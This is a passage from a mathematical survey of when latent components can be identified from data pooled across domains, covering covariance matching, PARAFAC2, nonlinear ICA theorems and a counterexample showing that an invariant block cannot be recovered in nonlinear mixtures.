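where z has the same distribution everywhere and D_u is a diagonal matrix of domain-specific scalings d_1, …, d_n, none of them zero. The covariance matrix G of z can be any positive definite matrix. Subjects may thus differ in how strongly each network fluctuates, but not in which networks fluctuate together.

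Their algorithm, Multi-Domain Covariance Matching or MuDo-CoM, looks for the A, D_u and G that best reproduce the sample covariances S_u:

minimise Σ_u ‖ S_u − A D_u G D_u Aᵀ ‖²,

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The analyst then computes z from x by inverting the estimated A and D_u. If G is restricted to diagonal matrices, the problem becomes joint diagonalisation.

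Xu and colleagues prove that the covariances determine A up to the order and scale of its columns if the scalings vary enough. The proof starts from an alternative model that fits every domain. Each of its components is a weighted sum of the true ones, and true component r enters alternative component p with weight d_r t_rp, where t_rp is the same in all domains. The alternative model must also have fixed correlations, so the squared correlation C_pq between its components p and q is the same number in every domain:

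(Σ d_r d_s G_rs t_rp t_sq)² = C_pq (Σ d_r d_s G_rs t_rp t_sp)(Σ d_r d_s G_rs t_rq t_sq),

where the sums run over all r and s. Both sides are polynomials of degree four in the scalings. Moving everything to one side leaves a sum of products such as d_1⁴, d_1³d_2 and d_1²d_2², each with a coefficient that does not depend on the domain. Every domain supplies one linear equation for these coefficients. If there are as many independent equations as products, all the coefficients must be zero.

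The coefficient of d_a⁴ is G_aa² t_ap² t_aq² (1 − C_pq). Two different components cannot be perfectly correlated, so C_pq is less than 1, and either t_ap or t_aq must be zero. So no true component enters two components of the alternative model. Since the alternative model has n linearly independent components, each must be a rescaled copy of one true component.

There are C(n + 3, 4) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/24 products of degree four in n scalings, which gives 5 domains for two components, 70 for five and 715 for ten.

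The psychometricians Harshman and Lundy proved almost the same theorem thirty years earlier, in *Uniqueness Proof for a Family of Models …* (1996). They studied the same covariance model, which their field calls PARAFAC2, and reached the same count from the same products of four scalings. Their proof requires every pair of components to be correlated, a restriction that Xu and colleagues remove. Psychometricians also originally used the covariance-matching loss to fit PARAFAC2. Xu and colleagues mention PARAFAC2 only as a method for tables of unequal size, and in their experiments they compare MuDo-CoM with the older PARAFAC, which assumes uncorrelated components.

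Covariances do not determine the signs of the scalings. Replacing D_u by −D_u leaves A D_u G D_u Aᵀ unchanged, so a recovered component may have its sign flipped in some domains and not in others. Xu and colleagues allow each component to flip independently. Correlated components have less freedom, because flipping only one of a correlated pair reverses the sign of their covariance, which is detectable in the data. When every pair is correlated, as in the theorem of Harshman and Lundy, either all components in a domain flip or none do. If the scalings are standard deviations, they are all positive, so there is no ambiguity.

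### Two or more invariant components

The theorem of Xu and colleagues cannot apply when two components are invariant. It requires the matrix with one row per domain and one column per product of scalings to have full rank. If components 1 and 2 are invariant, then d_1 = d_2 = 1 in every domain, so the columns for d_1⁴ and d_2⁴ both consist of ones and the matrix is singular. Many other columns coincide too. With five components, two of them invariant, the matrix has 70 columns but only 35 distinct ones. Adding domains does not help, because the matching columns are equal in every domain.

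This limit would remain even with a better proof, because D_u multiplies both invariant components by 1. We can therefore replace them with any two linearly independent combinations of the two, adjust A and G to match, and get the same covariances in every domain. The same is true of any two components whose scalings are proportional across domains.

But in this case the covariances can still identify each changing component individually and the invariant ones as a block. With n_c invariant components there are only C(n_s + 4, 4) distinct products. If the domains give that many independent equations, the step with d_a⁴ still works for every changing component, so each enters only one component of the alternative model. The other n_c components of the alternative model then contain only invariant components. A recovered changing component also cannot include an invariant part, because its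 correlation with the invariant block would then vary with its scaling. With ten components, four of them changing, the argument needs 70 domains instead of 715.

This result is stronger than the one from stationary subspace analysis, because fixed correlations mean that no function of the invariant components can have been added to the changing ones. However, it relies on an assumption that may be false.

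### How many domains are really necessary

The large domain counts come from a worst-case proof, and Harshman and Lundy do not regard them as the minimum. For two components, ten Berge and Kiers worked out exactly how many domains are needed. Five suffice if no two have proportional scalings, and four suffice except in coincidental cases. Three suffice if the analyst requires all scalings to be non-negative, but without that requirement a false solution always remains. For three components, where the theorem requires 15 domains, their simulations suggested that the minimum is five.

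Kiers, ten Berge and Bro (1999), in *PARAFAC2*, conjectured that four domains are enough in practice for any number of components. They based this on a count of equations and unknowns. If the scalings and component variances in the first domain are fixed at 1, the unknowns are the n² entries of A, n(n − 1)/2 correlations and n scalings for each further domain. Every domain supplies n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances, each of which gives one equation. With one domain, there are n(n − 1) more unknowns than equations. Each further domain adds n(n − 1)/2 more equations than unknowns, so the two counts are equal at three domains for any n. This typically leaves a finite number of solutions, and a fourth domain should single out the true one.

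The conjecture is unproven and conflicts with the earlier simulations for three components, though Kiers and colleagues consider the algorithm used there less reliable than their own. In their own noise-free simulations, six domains were enough to recover the patterns and scalings of three components in all 20 datasets.

### Simulations

Xu and colleagues tested MuDo-CoM on simulated data with known components. The basic setting has 20 domains of 5,000 samples each and ten Gaussian components that influence one another through a random network of 20 links. In each domain, every component has a random scaling between 0.2 and 1. They computed the MCC within each domain and averaged it over domains, so that flipped signs would not count as errors. They ran FastICA, a standard algorithm for independent component analysis, on the pooled data from all domains. The table shows the average over five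 runs.

| Setting | MuDo-CoM | Joint diagonalisation | FastICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic setting | 0.999 | 0.823 | 0.783 |
| 10 domains instead of 20 | 0.998 | 0.820 | 0.782 |
| 1,000 samples per domain | 0.988 | 0.823 | 0.784 |
| 200 samples per domain | 0.900 | 0.823 | 0.784 |
| Nonlinear links between components | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.857 |
| Uncorrelated components | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Ten domains were enough for near-perfect recovery of ten components, although the theorem requires 715. With 20 components and 40 domains, the score was 0.998, although the theorem requires 8,855 domains. As in the psychometric results, randomly drawn scalings are far from the worst case.

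The MCC scores of 0.78 and 0.82 overstate how well the older methods recover the components, because correlation between the true components inflates the MCC. The Amari distance compares the estimated mixing matrix with the true one and is 0 for a perfect match. It is 0.10 for MuDo-CoM, 0.94 for joint diagonalisation and 1.04 for FastICA, a wider gap than in the MCC scores.

MuDo-CoM loses most of its advantage when samples are small. With 200 samples per domain, the MCC pooled over all domains, which also depends on the estimated scalings, was 0.795 for MuDo-CoM and 0.788 for joint diagonalisation. If the components are uncorrelated, the older methods recover them slightly better within each domain.

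The loss is not convex, so a search can end in a poor solution. Kiers and colleagues had the same problem with PARAFAC2, even with an algorithm that fits the data directly and found good solutions more reliably than covariance matching did. With three domains, 25 of 400 runs ended in a suboptimal solution, and with six, 195 did. They recommend several random starts, and more when there are more domains. Xu and colleagues used three starts in their simulations and kept the solution with the lowest loss.

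They also violated the assumptions one at a time. Measurement noise did little harm, even when the algorithm had to estimate its variance. Changes in the model between domains did much more harm. When they added random perturbations to the mixing matrix in each domain, the pooled MCC fell from 1.00 to 0.95, 0.85 and 0.68 as the perturbation size rose to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Perturbing the correlations between components by the same amounts gave 0.98, 0.90 and 0.52. The method therefore tolerates small differences in correlation between domains, but at 0.2 it scored lower than joint diagonalisation did on unperturbed data (0.79).

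The method is also less accurate when the mixing is nonlinear. Xu and colleagues passed five components through a neural network with one, two or three layers of leaky ReLU units, which apply a smaller slope to negative inputs than to positive ones. The MCC was 1.00 for a linear mixture and fell to 0.93 with one layer, 0.81 with two and 0.73 with three.

### Brain scans from 565 subjects

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to resting-state functional MRI recordings from CamCAN, a British study of ageing. Each of the 565 subjects is a domain, with 261 time points for each of 264 brain regions. They assumed five components, following earlier work on these data. The theorem then requires 70 domains, far fewer than the data provide.

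MuDo-CoM found strongly correlated components, one pair with a correlation of 0.96. The other methods found almost uncorrelated components, as their design requires. Three of the five components, covering mainly auditory and visual areas, may be parts of one larger network. Another contrasts the upper and lower halves of the brain and matches no known resting-state network.

Xu and colleagues had no true components to compare against, so they checked stability by refitting the model to 20 resampled versions of the data and comparing the results with the original estimates. The average MCC was 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.11. This shows that the method finds similar components again, but a method with wrong assumptions could do the same. The score is also easy to reach when components are nearly copies of one another, because mistaking one for another barely lowers it.

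Stable results therefore do not show whether the correlations between networks are the same in all subjects. Subjects in an ageing study differ widely in age, and the simulations suggest that the estimates could be far off if the correlations change with age. Each subject also has only 261 time points, about the sample size at which the method had little advantage in simulation.

### Domains with different mixing matrices

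All the methods so far in this section compare domains that share a mixing matrix. Biologists who study single cells often cannot assume this. They may photograph some cells and sequence the genes of others, but both procedures destroy the cell, so the data are unpaired, with no cell measured both ways. The two domains also differ in the kind and even the number of measurements. Covariances can't link the domains, because they determine each domain's mixing matrix only up to a separate rotation.

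In *Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning* (2023), Sturma, Drton and colleagues solve the linear version of this problem with non-Gaussian components. Each domain e has its own mixing matrix G_e, and its measurements depend on components shared by all domains and on components specific to that domain. The shared components may influence one another, but they are independent of the domain-specific ones. The number of shared components is unknown.

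Sturma and colleagues first express every component in terms of independent errors. They assume a linear model z = Mz + ε, where M contains the components' influences on one another and the error terms ε are independent. Solving for z gives z = (I − M)⁻¹ε, so the measurements in each domain are a linear mixture of independent errors. Applying ordinary independent component analysis to each domain separately then recovers that domain's errors up to order, sign and scale.

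The second step is to match errors across domains by their distributions. Suppose the photographs yield three errors, one with a long tail on one side, one with two unequal peaks, and one with a milder skew. If the gene data yield two errors distributed like the first two, the analyst concludes that those two are shared and that the third is specific to the photographs.

For the match to be reliable, no two errors may have the same distribution, even after the sign of one is flipped. Each distribution must also be asymmetric, which rules out Gaussian errors. A symmetric error has the same distribution with either sign, so the analyst could not tell whether a high value in the photographs corresponds to a high or a low value in the gene data. Finally, each G_e must have full column rank, which requires each domain to have at least as many measurements as components.

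Under these conditions, Sturma and colleagues prove that the distributions of the separate domains determine the joint distribution of all the measurements, even though no two domains are observed together. An analyst can then translate between domains. For example, the analyst can compute a cell's shared errors from its photograph, then use them to compute the expected gene measurements, setting the gene-specific errors to their mean of zero.

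The matching recovers the errors, but recovering the shared components requires further assumptions about which components affect which measurements. Unlike joint diagonalisation, the method does not use changes in variance between domains. A shared component can also differ in scale between domains, since G_e can absorb the difference. But if the shape of a shared error's distribution differed between domains, the error would look specific to one domain, and two unrelated errors with the same distribution would look shared.

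## Nonlinear mixtures: recovering the components that change

When the mixing function is nonlinear, covariances no longer provide enough information to recover the changing components, but the full distributions in different domains can. If n_s components change, n_s + 1 sufficiently different domains determine them as a block, and 2n_s + 1 determine each one separately. Neither number depends on how many components are invariant. Both come from the same equation, which compares how likely an observation is in two domains.

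### From time segments to domains

The first general proof used time series. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a series into segments and trained a neural network to tell which segment a data point came from. A network that does this optimally learns how much more likely each data point is in one segment than in another. They proved that its last hidden layer is then a linear mixture of n values, each a fixed function of one component, such as its absolute value. Linear ICA undoes this mixture. The components' distributions must vary across segments in n independent ways, which takes at least n + 1 segments.

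The proof assumes that each component follows an exponential family. In such a family, the log-density of z_i is a fixed baseline plus a weighted sum of k fixed functions of z_i, where k is the order of the family. Only the weights and a normalising constant differ between domains. A Gaussian with changing mean and variance has order 2, because its log-density is a weighted sum of z_i and z_i². If only the mean or only the variance changes, the order is 1.

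Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, removed the restriction to exponential families and replaced the segment number with any observed variable that influences the components, such as a class label or the previous value of the series. Their theorem requires 2n + 1 suitably different values of that variable. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, assumed exponential families again but allowed noisy measurements and fewer components than measurements. Their theorem requires nk + 1 domains. They fitted the model with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress observations into latent variables and reconstruct them. In a simulation with five components and 40 segments, its MCC was above 0.95, while three autoencoders that ignored the segment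 labels failed to recover the components.

Khemakhem and colleagues do not consider the exponential-family assumption very restrictive, because exponential families can approximate practically any distribution. But a close approximation may need a large k, and the required number of domains grows with k. With 64 components and k = 10, the theorem with this assumption requires 641 domains, compared with 129 for the theorem without it.

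Both theorems also require every component to change. Each assumes that a certain matrix is invertible, which fails if a component is invariant because part of the matrix is then zero. Hyvärinen and Morioka had already noted that their method still finds the changing components when others are stationary. Kong and colleagues proved a result of this kind for general distributions.

### Why 2n_s + 1 domains are enough

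As before, let z be the true components of an observation and ẑ those of an alternative model that fits every domain. Then z = φ(ẑ), where φ = g⁻¹ ∘ ĝ is the inverse of the earlier map h. The aim is to show that each true changing component depends on only one coordinate of ẑ.

Write q_i(z_i, u) for the log-density of component i in domain u. Because the components are independent within each domain, the log-density of z is the sum of these terms, and the same holds for ẑ. The formula for a change of variables gives

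Σ q̂_i(ẑ_i, u) = Σ q_i(z_i, u) + log |det J(ẑ)|,

where the sums run over all n components and J is the Jacobian of φ, with entries ∂z_i/∂ẑ_k. The last term corrects for the way φ stretches or compresses space. Nobody knows its value, but it is the same in every domain, because φ is.

Subtracting the equation for a base domain, numbered 0, therefore removes it. Let d_i(z_i, u) = q_i(z_i, u) − q_i(z_i, 0) be the change in a component's log-density between the two domains. For an invariant component this is zero, which leaves

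Σ d̂_j(ẑ_j, u) = Σ d_i(z_i, u),

where both sums now run over the changing components only. Each side is the log of the ratio between the density of x in domain u and its density in domain 0. This is the quantity that the classifier of Hyvärinen and Morioka learns. It depends only on the data, so every model that fits the data must reproduce it.

Next, differentiate both sides with respect to ẑ_k and then with respect to a different coordinate ẑ_l. Each term on the left involves only one coordinate of ẑ, so the left side becomes zero. On the right, the chain rule gives

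0 = Σ [ d_i″(z_i, u) · (∂z_i/∂ẑ_k)(∂z_i/∂ẑ_l) + d_i′(z_i, u) · ∂²z_i/∂ẑ_k∂ẑ_l ],

where primes denote derivatives with respect to z_i.

At any given point, and for any given pair k and l, this equation is linear in 2n_s unknowns, namely the product (∂z_i/∂ẑ_k)(∂z_i/∂ẑ_l) and the second derivative ∂²z_i/∂ẑ_k∂ẑ_l for each changing component i. The unknowns do not depend on the domain, but the coefficients d_i″ and d_i′ do, so each domain other than the base gives one equation in the same unknowns. If 2n_s of these equations are linearly independent, all the unknowns must be zero. This takes 2n_s + 1 domains, counting the base. In this theorem, sufficient variability means that the equations are linearly independent at every value of z_s.

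Since every product (∂z_i/∂ẑ_k)(∂z_i/∂ẑ_l) is zero, at most one entry in row i of the Jacobian can be nonzero. At least one must be, because φ is invertible, so at each point z_i depends on exactly one coordinate of ẑ. That coordinate could still differ between points, but Hyvärinen and colleagues rule this out by continuity. If z_i depended on ẑ_1 at one point and on ẑ_2 at another, then somewhere on a path between them ∂z_i/∂ẑ_1 would have to reach zero before ∂z_i/∂ẑ_2 became nonzero. The whole row would be zero there, which contradicts invertibility.

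The remaining step is to show that each true changing component corresponds to an estimated changing component. Kong and colleagues argue that if a changing component z_i depended only on an invariant ẑ_k, z_i would have the same distribution in every domain, contradicting the assumption that it changes. Two true components cannot depend on the same ẑ_k, because two rows of the Jacobian would then be proportional. Each of the n_s changing components is therefore an invertible function of its own changing coordinate of ẑ, which is component-wise identification.

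In the earlier example, with n = 64 and n_s = 4, the theorem of Kong and colleagues requires 9 domains. The older theorems require 129, and they also require all 64 components to change, so they do not apply when 60 are invariant, however many domains there are. But a dataset may have fewer than nine domains. Kong and colleagues used these values of n and n_s for PACS, a collection of images in four styles (art, cartoon, photo and sketch). Four domains satisfy their condition for only one changing component, so their theorem does not explain how the method performs on those images.

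The proof also wastes information by solving the equations separately for each pair k and l, although the same first derivatives appear in many pairs. It shows that 2n_s + 1 domains are sufficient, but not that they are necessary.

### A block from n_s + 1 domains

Recovering the changing components as a block takes only first derivatives. Let ẑ_j be one of the invariant coordinates of the alternative model, and differentiate the equation for the log-ratio with respect to it. The left side contains only changing coordinates, so it becomes zero, and

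0 = Σ d_i′(z_i, u) · ∂z_i/∂ẑ_j.

This equation has only n_s unknowns, so n_s + 1 domains can force them all to be zero. The true changing components then do not depend on the invariant coordinates of the alternative model. Li, Cai and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* and called it subspace identification. Their introduction gives the requirement as n + 1 domains, but the theorem needs only n_s + 1. With four changing components, that is five domains instead of nine.

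This makes z_s a function of ẑ_s alone. Sun, Ng and colleagues (2024) show in *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* that this function is invertible, using the block of zeros in the Jacobian. These zeros make the determinant the product of two smaller determinants, one for each group of components. The full determinant is not zero, so neither factor is. So ẑ_s contains everything about z_s and nothing about z_c. The equations do not constrain the invariant estimate ẑ_c, which could still depend on z_s, so recovering the invariant block takes a separate argument.

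Both theorems assume that all n components are independent within each domain, but their proofs need less. The first needs the changing components to be independent of one another and of the invariant block. The invariant components may depend on each other in any way that is the same in every domain, because their joint density cancels when we subtract the base domain's log-density. The proof for the block needs only that the two groups are independent of each other. The changing components may be correlated among themselves, even differently in each domain, if we replace d_i′ with the partial derivatives of the change in their joint log-density. Both proofs fail if the two groups are dependent, because z_c would then remain in the log-ratio. The same kind of dependence caused the ambiguity in stationary subspace analysis.

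A wrong guess for n_s also affects the two results differently. In the proof for single components, the left side vanishes whether or not the alternative model treats ẑ_k and ẑ_l as changing, so the analyst still recovers each true changing component separately when the model allows too many to change. By contrast, a block that is too large can absorb invariant components. Sun and colleagues varied the guess in a simulation with two changing components out of four. With nine domains, the MCC was 0.880 for the correct guess, 0.834 when the model allowed three components to change and 0.868 when it allowed all four. These results fit the argument, though the simulation used only five random seeds.

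### Testing the condition on Gaussian components

The variability condition is abstract, and Gaussian components are a good way to see what it demands. Suppose that only the attention network changes, with mean μ_u and variance σ_u² in domain u. Let a_u = 1/σ_u² and b_u = μ_u/σ_u². The log-density is −½a_u z² + b_u z plus a constant, so

d′ = (b_u − b_0) − (a_u − a_0)z and d″ = −(a_u − a_0).

With one changing component there are two unknowns, so the theorem requires three domains. The two equations are independent exactly when

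(a_1 − a_0)(b_2 − b_0) ≠ (a_2 − a_0)(b_1 − b_0).

The condition does not depend on the value of z. If we plot each domain as a point (a_u, b_u) in a plane, the three points must not lie on one line.

In the two subjects from the earlier examples, attention has mean 0 and variances 1 and 4, which gives the points (1, 0) and (0.25, 0). A third subject with mean 1 and variance 1 adds the point (1, 1). The condition now holds, even though the second subject differs from the first only in variance and the third differs from the first only in mean.

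If only the mean changes, a_u is the same in every domain, so the points lie on a line. If only the variance changes, the mean is fixed at some μ, possibly zero, so b_u = μa_u and the points again lie on a line. The condition therefore fails in both cases, however many domains there are. It can also fail when both the mean and variance change. For example, means of 0, 1 and 4/3 with variances of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 give the points (1, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 4), which are also on one line.

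With several changing components, each domain corresponds to a point with 2n_s coordinates, and the 2n_s + 1 points must not all lie in one hyperplane. Means and variances drawn independently at random satisfy this condition with probability 1. This contradicts Hyvärinen and colleagues' remark that Gaussians with changing mean and variance are too simple for their theorem. Their second theorem also contradicts the remark, because it excludes every exponential family of order 1, and a Gaussian whose mean and variance can both change has order 2.

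Passing the test does not guarantee good estimates. In the simulation described earlier, Kong and colleagues drew the means and variances of the two changing Gaussian components at random, so the five domains that the theorem requires should have been enough. But the MCC was only 0.80 with five domains. It reached 0.90 with seven, close to the score with nine. Five randomly placed points can lie close to a hyperplane, which makes the right solution hard to distinguish from wrong ones in a finite sample.

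### When the test fails

The components may be recoverable even when the test fails. As Sun and colleagues point out, the block result is enough when only one component changes, because the block is then that single component. Two domains are then enough to recover attention, whether only its mean or only its variance changes. If only the mean shifts, d′ is a nonzero constant, so the condition for the block holds everywhere. If only the variance changes, d′ = −(a_u − a_0)z is zero at z = 0, where the equation does not constrain the derivatives ∂z/∂ẑ_j. But these derivatives are zero at every other point, so by continuity they are zero at z = 0 too. This agrees with the linear case, in which a change of variance between two subjects was enough to isolate attention.

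With two or more changing components, the result depends on what changes. Suppose first that only the means shift and that every component has variance 1. Then each d_i is linear in z_i. If there are n_s + 1 domains whose means shift in independent directions, z_s is a linear function of ẑ_s. The remaining linear problem has no solution, because rotating the changing components gives another set of independent Gaussians with variance 1 and different means, which fits equally well in every domain. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable, so no number of domains will separate the components.

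If only the variances change, the components can be separated individually, and there is a short argument for it. Suppose that both the true and the alternative changing components are Gaussian with mean zero. The log-ratio is then a weighted sum of squares, and n_s + 1 domains with independently varying weights give

z_i² = Σ t_ij ẑ_j² + c_i

for some constants t_ij and c_i, where the sum runs over the changing coordinates. Differentiating with respect to ẑ_j gives z_i · ∂z_i/∂ẑ_j = t_ij ẑ_j. Wherever z_i = 0, the left side is zero, so ẑ_j must also be zero for every j with t_ij ≠ 0. But the points with z_i = 0 form a surface with n − 1 dimensions, and fixing two coordinates at zero would leave only n − 2. Exactly one t_ij therefore differs from zero. It follows that z_i² = t_ij ẑ_j², so z_i is a constant multiple of ẑ_j.

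The argument works because z² falls and then rises, so its slope is zero somewhere. The slope of z, the function that appears when only the mean shifts, is never zero. Khemakhem and colleagues draw this distinction in their theorem for families of order 1, which recovers single components if the function in the log-density is not monotonic. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved an earlier version for Gaussian components with changing variance.

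The next table shows how many domains are enough under linear and nonlinear mixing, and what can be recovered from them, when two or more Gaussian components change and the domains vary suitably. For linear mixing, suitable variation means that each changing component has a different variance ratio and none of the ratios equals 1.

| What changes between domains | Condition for 2n_s + 1 domains | Nonlinear mixing | Linear mixing |
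|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Holds | Single components, 2n_s + 1 domains | Single components, 2 domains |
| Variance only | Fails | Single components, n_s + 1 domains | Single components, 2 domains |
| Mean only | Fails | Block, n_s + 1 domains | Block, n_s + 1 domains |

Variance changes alone thus need fewer domains than changes in both parameters, because the second row rests on the stronger assumption that the components are Gaussian with a fixed mean. The general theorem makes no assumption about the form of the distributions. The second row is relevant to brain scans if subjects differ mainly in how strongly each network fluctuates, but the analyst has to defend the Gaussian assumption.

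The general theorem can apply when only a component's scale changes. If the component has heavy tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, its log-density does not have the simple form of an exponential family. Three different scales then satisfy the theorem's condition everywhere except at z = 0, and the conclusion extends to that point by continuity.

### When domains arrive one at a time

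Sun and colleagues studied the setting where domains arrive one after another, as when hospitals join a study, and an analyst may want to refine an existing model instead of starting again. When four components change, the two theorems give no guarantee for the first four domains. With five domains the analyst can identify the changing block, and with nine the components within it.

Sun and colleagues show that the condition for single components requires each changing component to have at least three different distributions across the domains. Suppose, for example, that attention has one distribution in healthy subjects and another in patients, and that the base domain is healthy. Then d′ and d″ are both zero in every healthy domain and take the same pair of values in every patient domain. The column of d′ values is therefore proportional to the column of d″ values, so the equations cannot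 have a unique solution, no matter how many subjects the study includes. Two distributions per component can satisfy the condition for the block.

Adding a domain can weaken the guarantee. Suppose that only z_1 changes between domains 0 and 1, and that both z_1 and z_2 change in domain 2. With the first two domains, z_1 is the only changing component, so the block theorem guarantees that it can be recovered individually. With all three, two components change, and three domains are enough to guarantee recovery only of the block that contains both.

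This is consistent with Xi and Bloem-Reddy's general result that a further domain can never add ambiguity, because the assumptions differ. An analyst who uses only domains 0 and 1 assumes that one component changes between them. A joint model of all three domains with two changing components drops that assumption, since it allows both components to change between domains 0 and 1. The analyst could keep the guarantee by requiring that only one component change between the first two domains in the joint model.

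The method of Sun and colleagues trains on each domain in turn. To retain what it has learned, it stores a small sample of the data from earlier domains. Whenever an update to the network would worsen the fit to a stored sample, the algorithm replaces it with the closest update that would not. In simulations, this performed nearly as well as training on all the domains together.

With four of the eight components changing, the MCC rose as domains arrived and levelled off at nine domains, the number the theorem requires. The match may be partly a coincidence, because in the simulation by Kong and colleagues the theorem required five domains but accuracy kept improving up to seven.

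Sun and colleagues also tested whether training on the domains in sequence preserves a component that a later domain would obscure. They simulated two Gaussian components, the first changing in the second domain and the other in the third. Sequential training recovered the first component with an MCC of 0.785, against 0.68 for joint training. The joint score is close to the 0.71 that an even blend of the two components would reach, as expected if they are identified only as a block. The sequential score is still far from 1, although the first two domains are enough in theory to recover the component exactly. With three random seeds, this is only modest evidence that the order of training matters.

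## Nonlinear mixtures: recovering the components that do not change

In a linear mixture with uncorrelated blocks, an analyst who has found the changing components can find the invariant ones too. This fails in a nonlinear mixture with two or more invariant components, because the estimated invariant block can depend on the changing components without altering the data in any domain. Unpaired domains therefore cannot determine the block, however many there are. The best-known theorem to the contrary assumes a condition that no set of domains can meet. Analysts can still recover the block if only one component is invariant, if they have paired samples, or if they can justify restrictions on the mixing function.

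### The theorem for the invariant block

As before, h = ĝ⁻¹ ∘ g maps the true components to those of an alternative model that fits every domain. Its first n_c outputs are the estimated invariant components, ẑ_c = h_c(z_c, z_s). Block identification requires that h_c does not depend on z_s.

Kong and colleagues state a theorem to this effect for independent components with smooth, positive densities. Its key assumption, domain variability, concerns regions of latent space, which are sets of possible values of z. A region that restricts only the invariant components, such as all scans in which vision exceeds 1, has the same probability in every domain. Domain variability requires every other region with nonzero probability in all domains to have different probabilities in at least two of them.

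The alternative model gives ẑ_c the same distribution in every domain, so for any ball B of values of ẑ_c, the region of all z with h_c(z) in B has the same probability in every domain. Suppose h_c depended on z_s. Then for some ball this region would restrict z_s as well as z_c. Kong and colleagues split off the part that restricts z_c alone, which has the same probability in every domain. By domain variability, the remainder has different probabilities in two domains, so the whole region does too, which is a contradiction. Hence h_c depends only on z_c. It is also invertible, by the argument Sun and colleagues use for the changing block, which relies on a block of zeros in the Jacobian.

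The theorem identifies z_c only as a block because the proof uses nothing about z_c except its fixed distribution, and any invertible function of z_c also has a fixed distribution. Requiring the components to be independent does not remove this ambiguity, as the earlier example of a fixed rotation of vision and hearing showed.

### An assumption that no domains satisfy

Unlike the theorems for the changing components, this one gives no number of domains. We can see why by testing its assumption on vision, z_1, which is invariant and symmetric around zero, and attention, z_3, which changes. Choose a threshold t and consider the region where

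attention is below t and vision is positive, or attention is above t and vision is negative.

Let p_u be the probability that attention is below t in domain u. Vision and attention are independent within each domain, so the region has probability

p_u · ½ + (1 − p_u) · ½ = ½.

The result is the same for every p_u. The region restricts both attention and vision, yet it has the same probability in every domain, which violates domain variability.

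Symmetry only makes the example easier to read. If vision has a skewed distribution, we can replace zero with the median, which every continuous distribution has. The assumption therefore fails for all continuous invariant components that are independent of the changing ones, regardless of how many domains we have or how much they differ. Kong and colleagues also assume this independence, so the conditions of their theorem contradict one another.

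They defend the assumption by arguing that, when there are many sufficiently different domains, the chance that a region has the same probability in all of them is "very slim". That is reasonable for a region chosen in advance, but the assumption covers every region, and we can construct a region for which the differences between domains cancel.

Several later papers use the same assumption. Li and colleagues apply it to one of four groups of latent components. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) and *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) both describe it as standard.

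Timilsina and colleagues allow z_c and z_s to depend on each other, so the calculation above does not apply to their model. The assumption still fails in their model for any finite number of domains. A 1940 theorem by Aleksei Lyapunov implies that, for any finite set of continuous distributions, some region has probability ½ under all of them. Applying the theorem separately to the values of z_s below and above a threshold lets us choose a region that restricts z_s too.

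### A rotation that no domain reveals

A theorem with an impossible assumption could still have a true conclusion. This one does not when two or more components are invariant.

Let z_c = (z_1, z_2) be vision and hearing, independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Let attention, z_3, be independent of them, with any distribution p(z_3 | u) in domain u. Define new components by

ẑ_c = R(θ(z_3)) z_c and ẑ_3 = z_3,

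where R(θ) rotates the plane by the angle θ, and the angle is a smooth function of attention that is not constant. We can undo this map by rotating back, z_c = R(−θ(ẑ_3)) ẑ_c, so it is invertible. At each value of attention it is an ordinary rotation, which preserves areas, so its Jacobian has determinant 1. The density of the new components in domain u is therefore the old density at the corresponding point:

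p̂(ẑ | u) = (1/2π) exp(−|R(−θ(ẑ_3)) ẑ_c|² / 2) · p(ẑ_3 | u) = (1/2π) exp(−|ẑ_c|² / 2) · p(ẑ_3 | u).

The second step holds because a rotation does not change the length of a vector. In every domain, the new components are independent, ẑ_c has the same distribution as z_c, and ẑ_3 has the same distribution as z_3. With the mixing function

ĝ(ẑ) = g(R(−θ(ẑ_3)) ẑ_c, ẑ_3),

which is also the same in every domain, the new model reproduces the data exactly. It meets every requirement of the original model, but its invariant block depends on attention. Since p(z_3 | u) is arbitrary, adding domains cannot rule it out.

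The error matters when an analyst uses the model to change one block and hold the other fixed. Suppose θ is 90 degrees times the value of attention. A scan with vision 1, hearing 0 and attention 0 has ẑ_c = (1, 0). The analyst asks how the scan would look if attention were 1 and the invariant block stayed the same. The model keeps ẑ_c at (1, 0), but when attention is 1, that estimate corresponds to vision 0 and hearing −1, so both have changed although the analyst meant to change neither.

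Trying to predict attention from ẑ_c, an obvious check for a leak, would not catch the mistake either. The two are independent, so the R² would be zero, just as it would be for a perfect estimate.

The example extends beyond Gaussian components. In a single domain, nonlinear ICA cannot identify the components because they can be transformed to be Gaussian and then rotated. The same construction works when the rotation angle depends on z_s, and it needs only two independent invariant components with smooth, positive densities.

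The simulation of Kong and colleagues has this structure, with two invariant Gaussian components of variance 1. They cite the rise in R² for the invariant block, up to 0.85 with nine domains, as support for the theorem. If the rotation angle is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of σ radians, the best prediction of z_c from ẑ_c is exp(−σ²/2) ẑ_c, with an R² of exp(−σ²). A score of 0.85 then corresponds to σ ≈ 0.40, or about 23 degrees. The simulation is therefore compatible with a sizeable leak, although the error may have other causes.

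The scores are still much better than an arbitrary choice among the equally good solutions would give, so training must favour some of them, probably the simpler ones. This preference is useful in practice, but the theorem does not explain it, and it may not hold for a different network or dataset.

One possible fix is to require domain variability only for the regions that an alternative model could produce. Shrestha and Fu describe a theorem of this kind for linear mixtures, which they proved with Timilsina in 2024. With one invariant component, the theorem's regions are slabs between parallel planes. Such a condition can hold if the domains share a mixing matrix. In the brain-scan example, any weighted sum that includes attention has a larger variance in the subject whose attention varies more. The fix fails for a general nonlinear g, because the rotation is an admissible alternative model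 and the condition would still have to cover its regions.

### One invariant component

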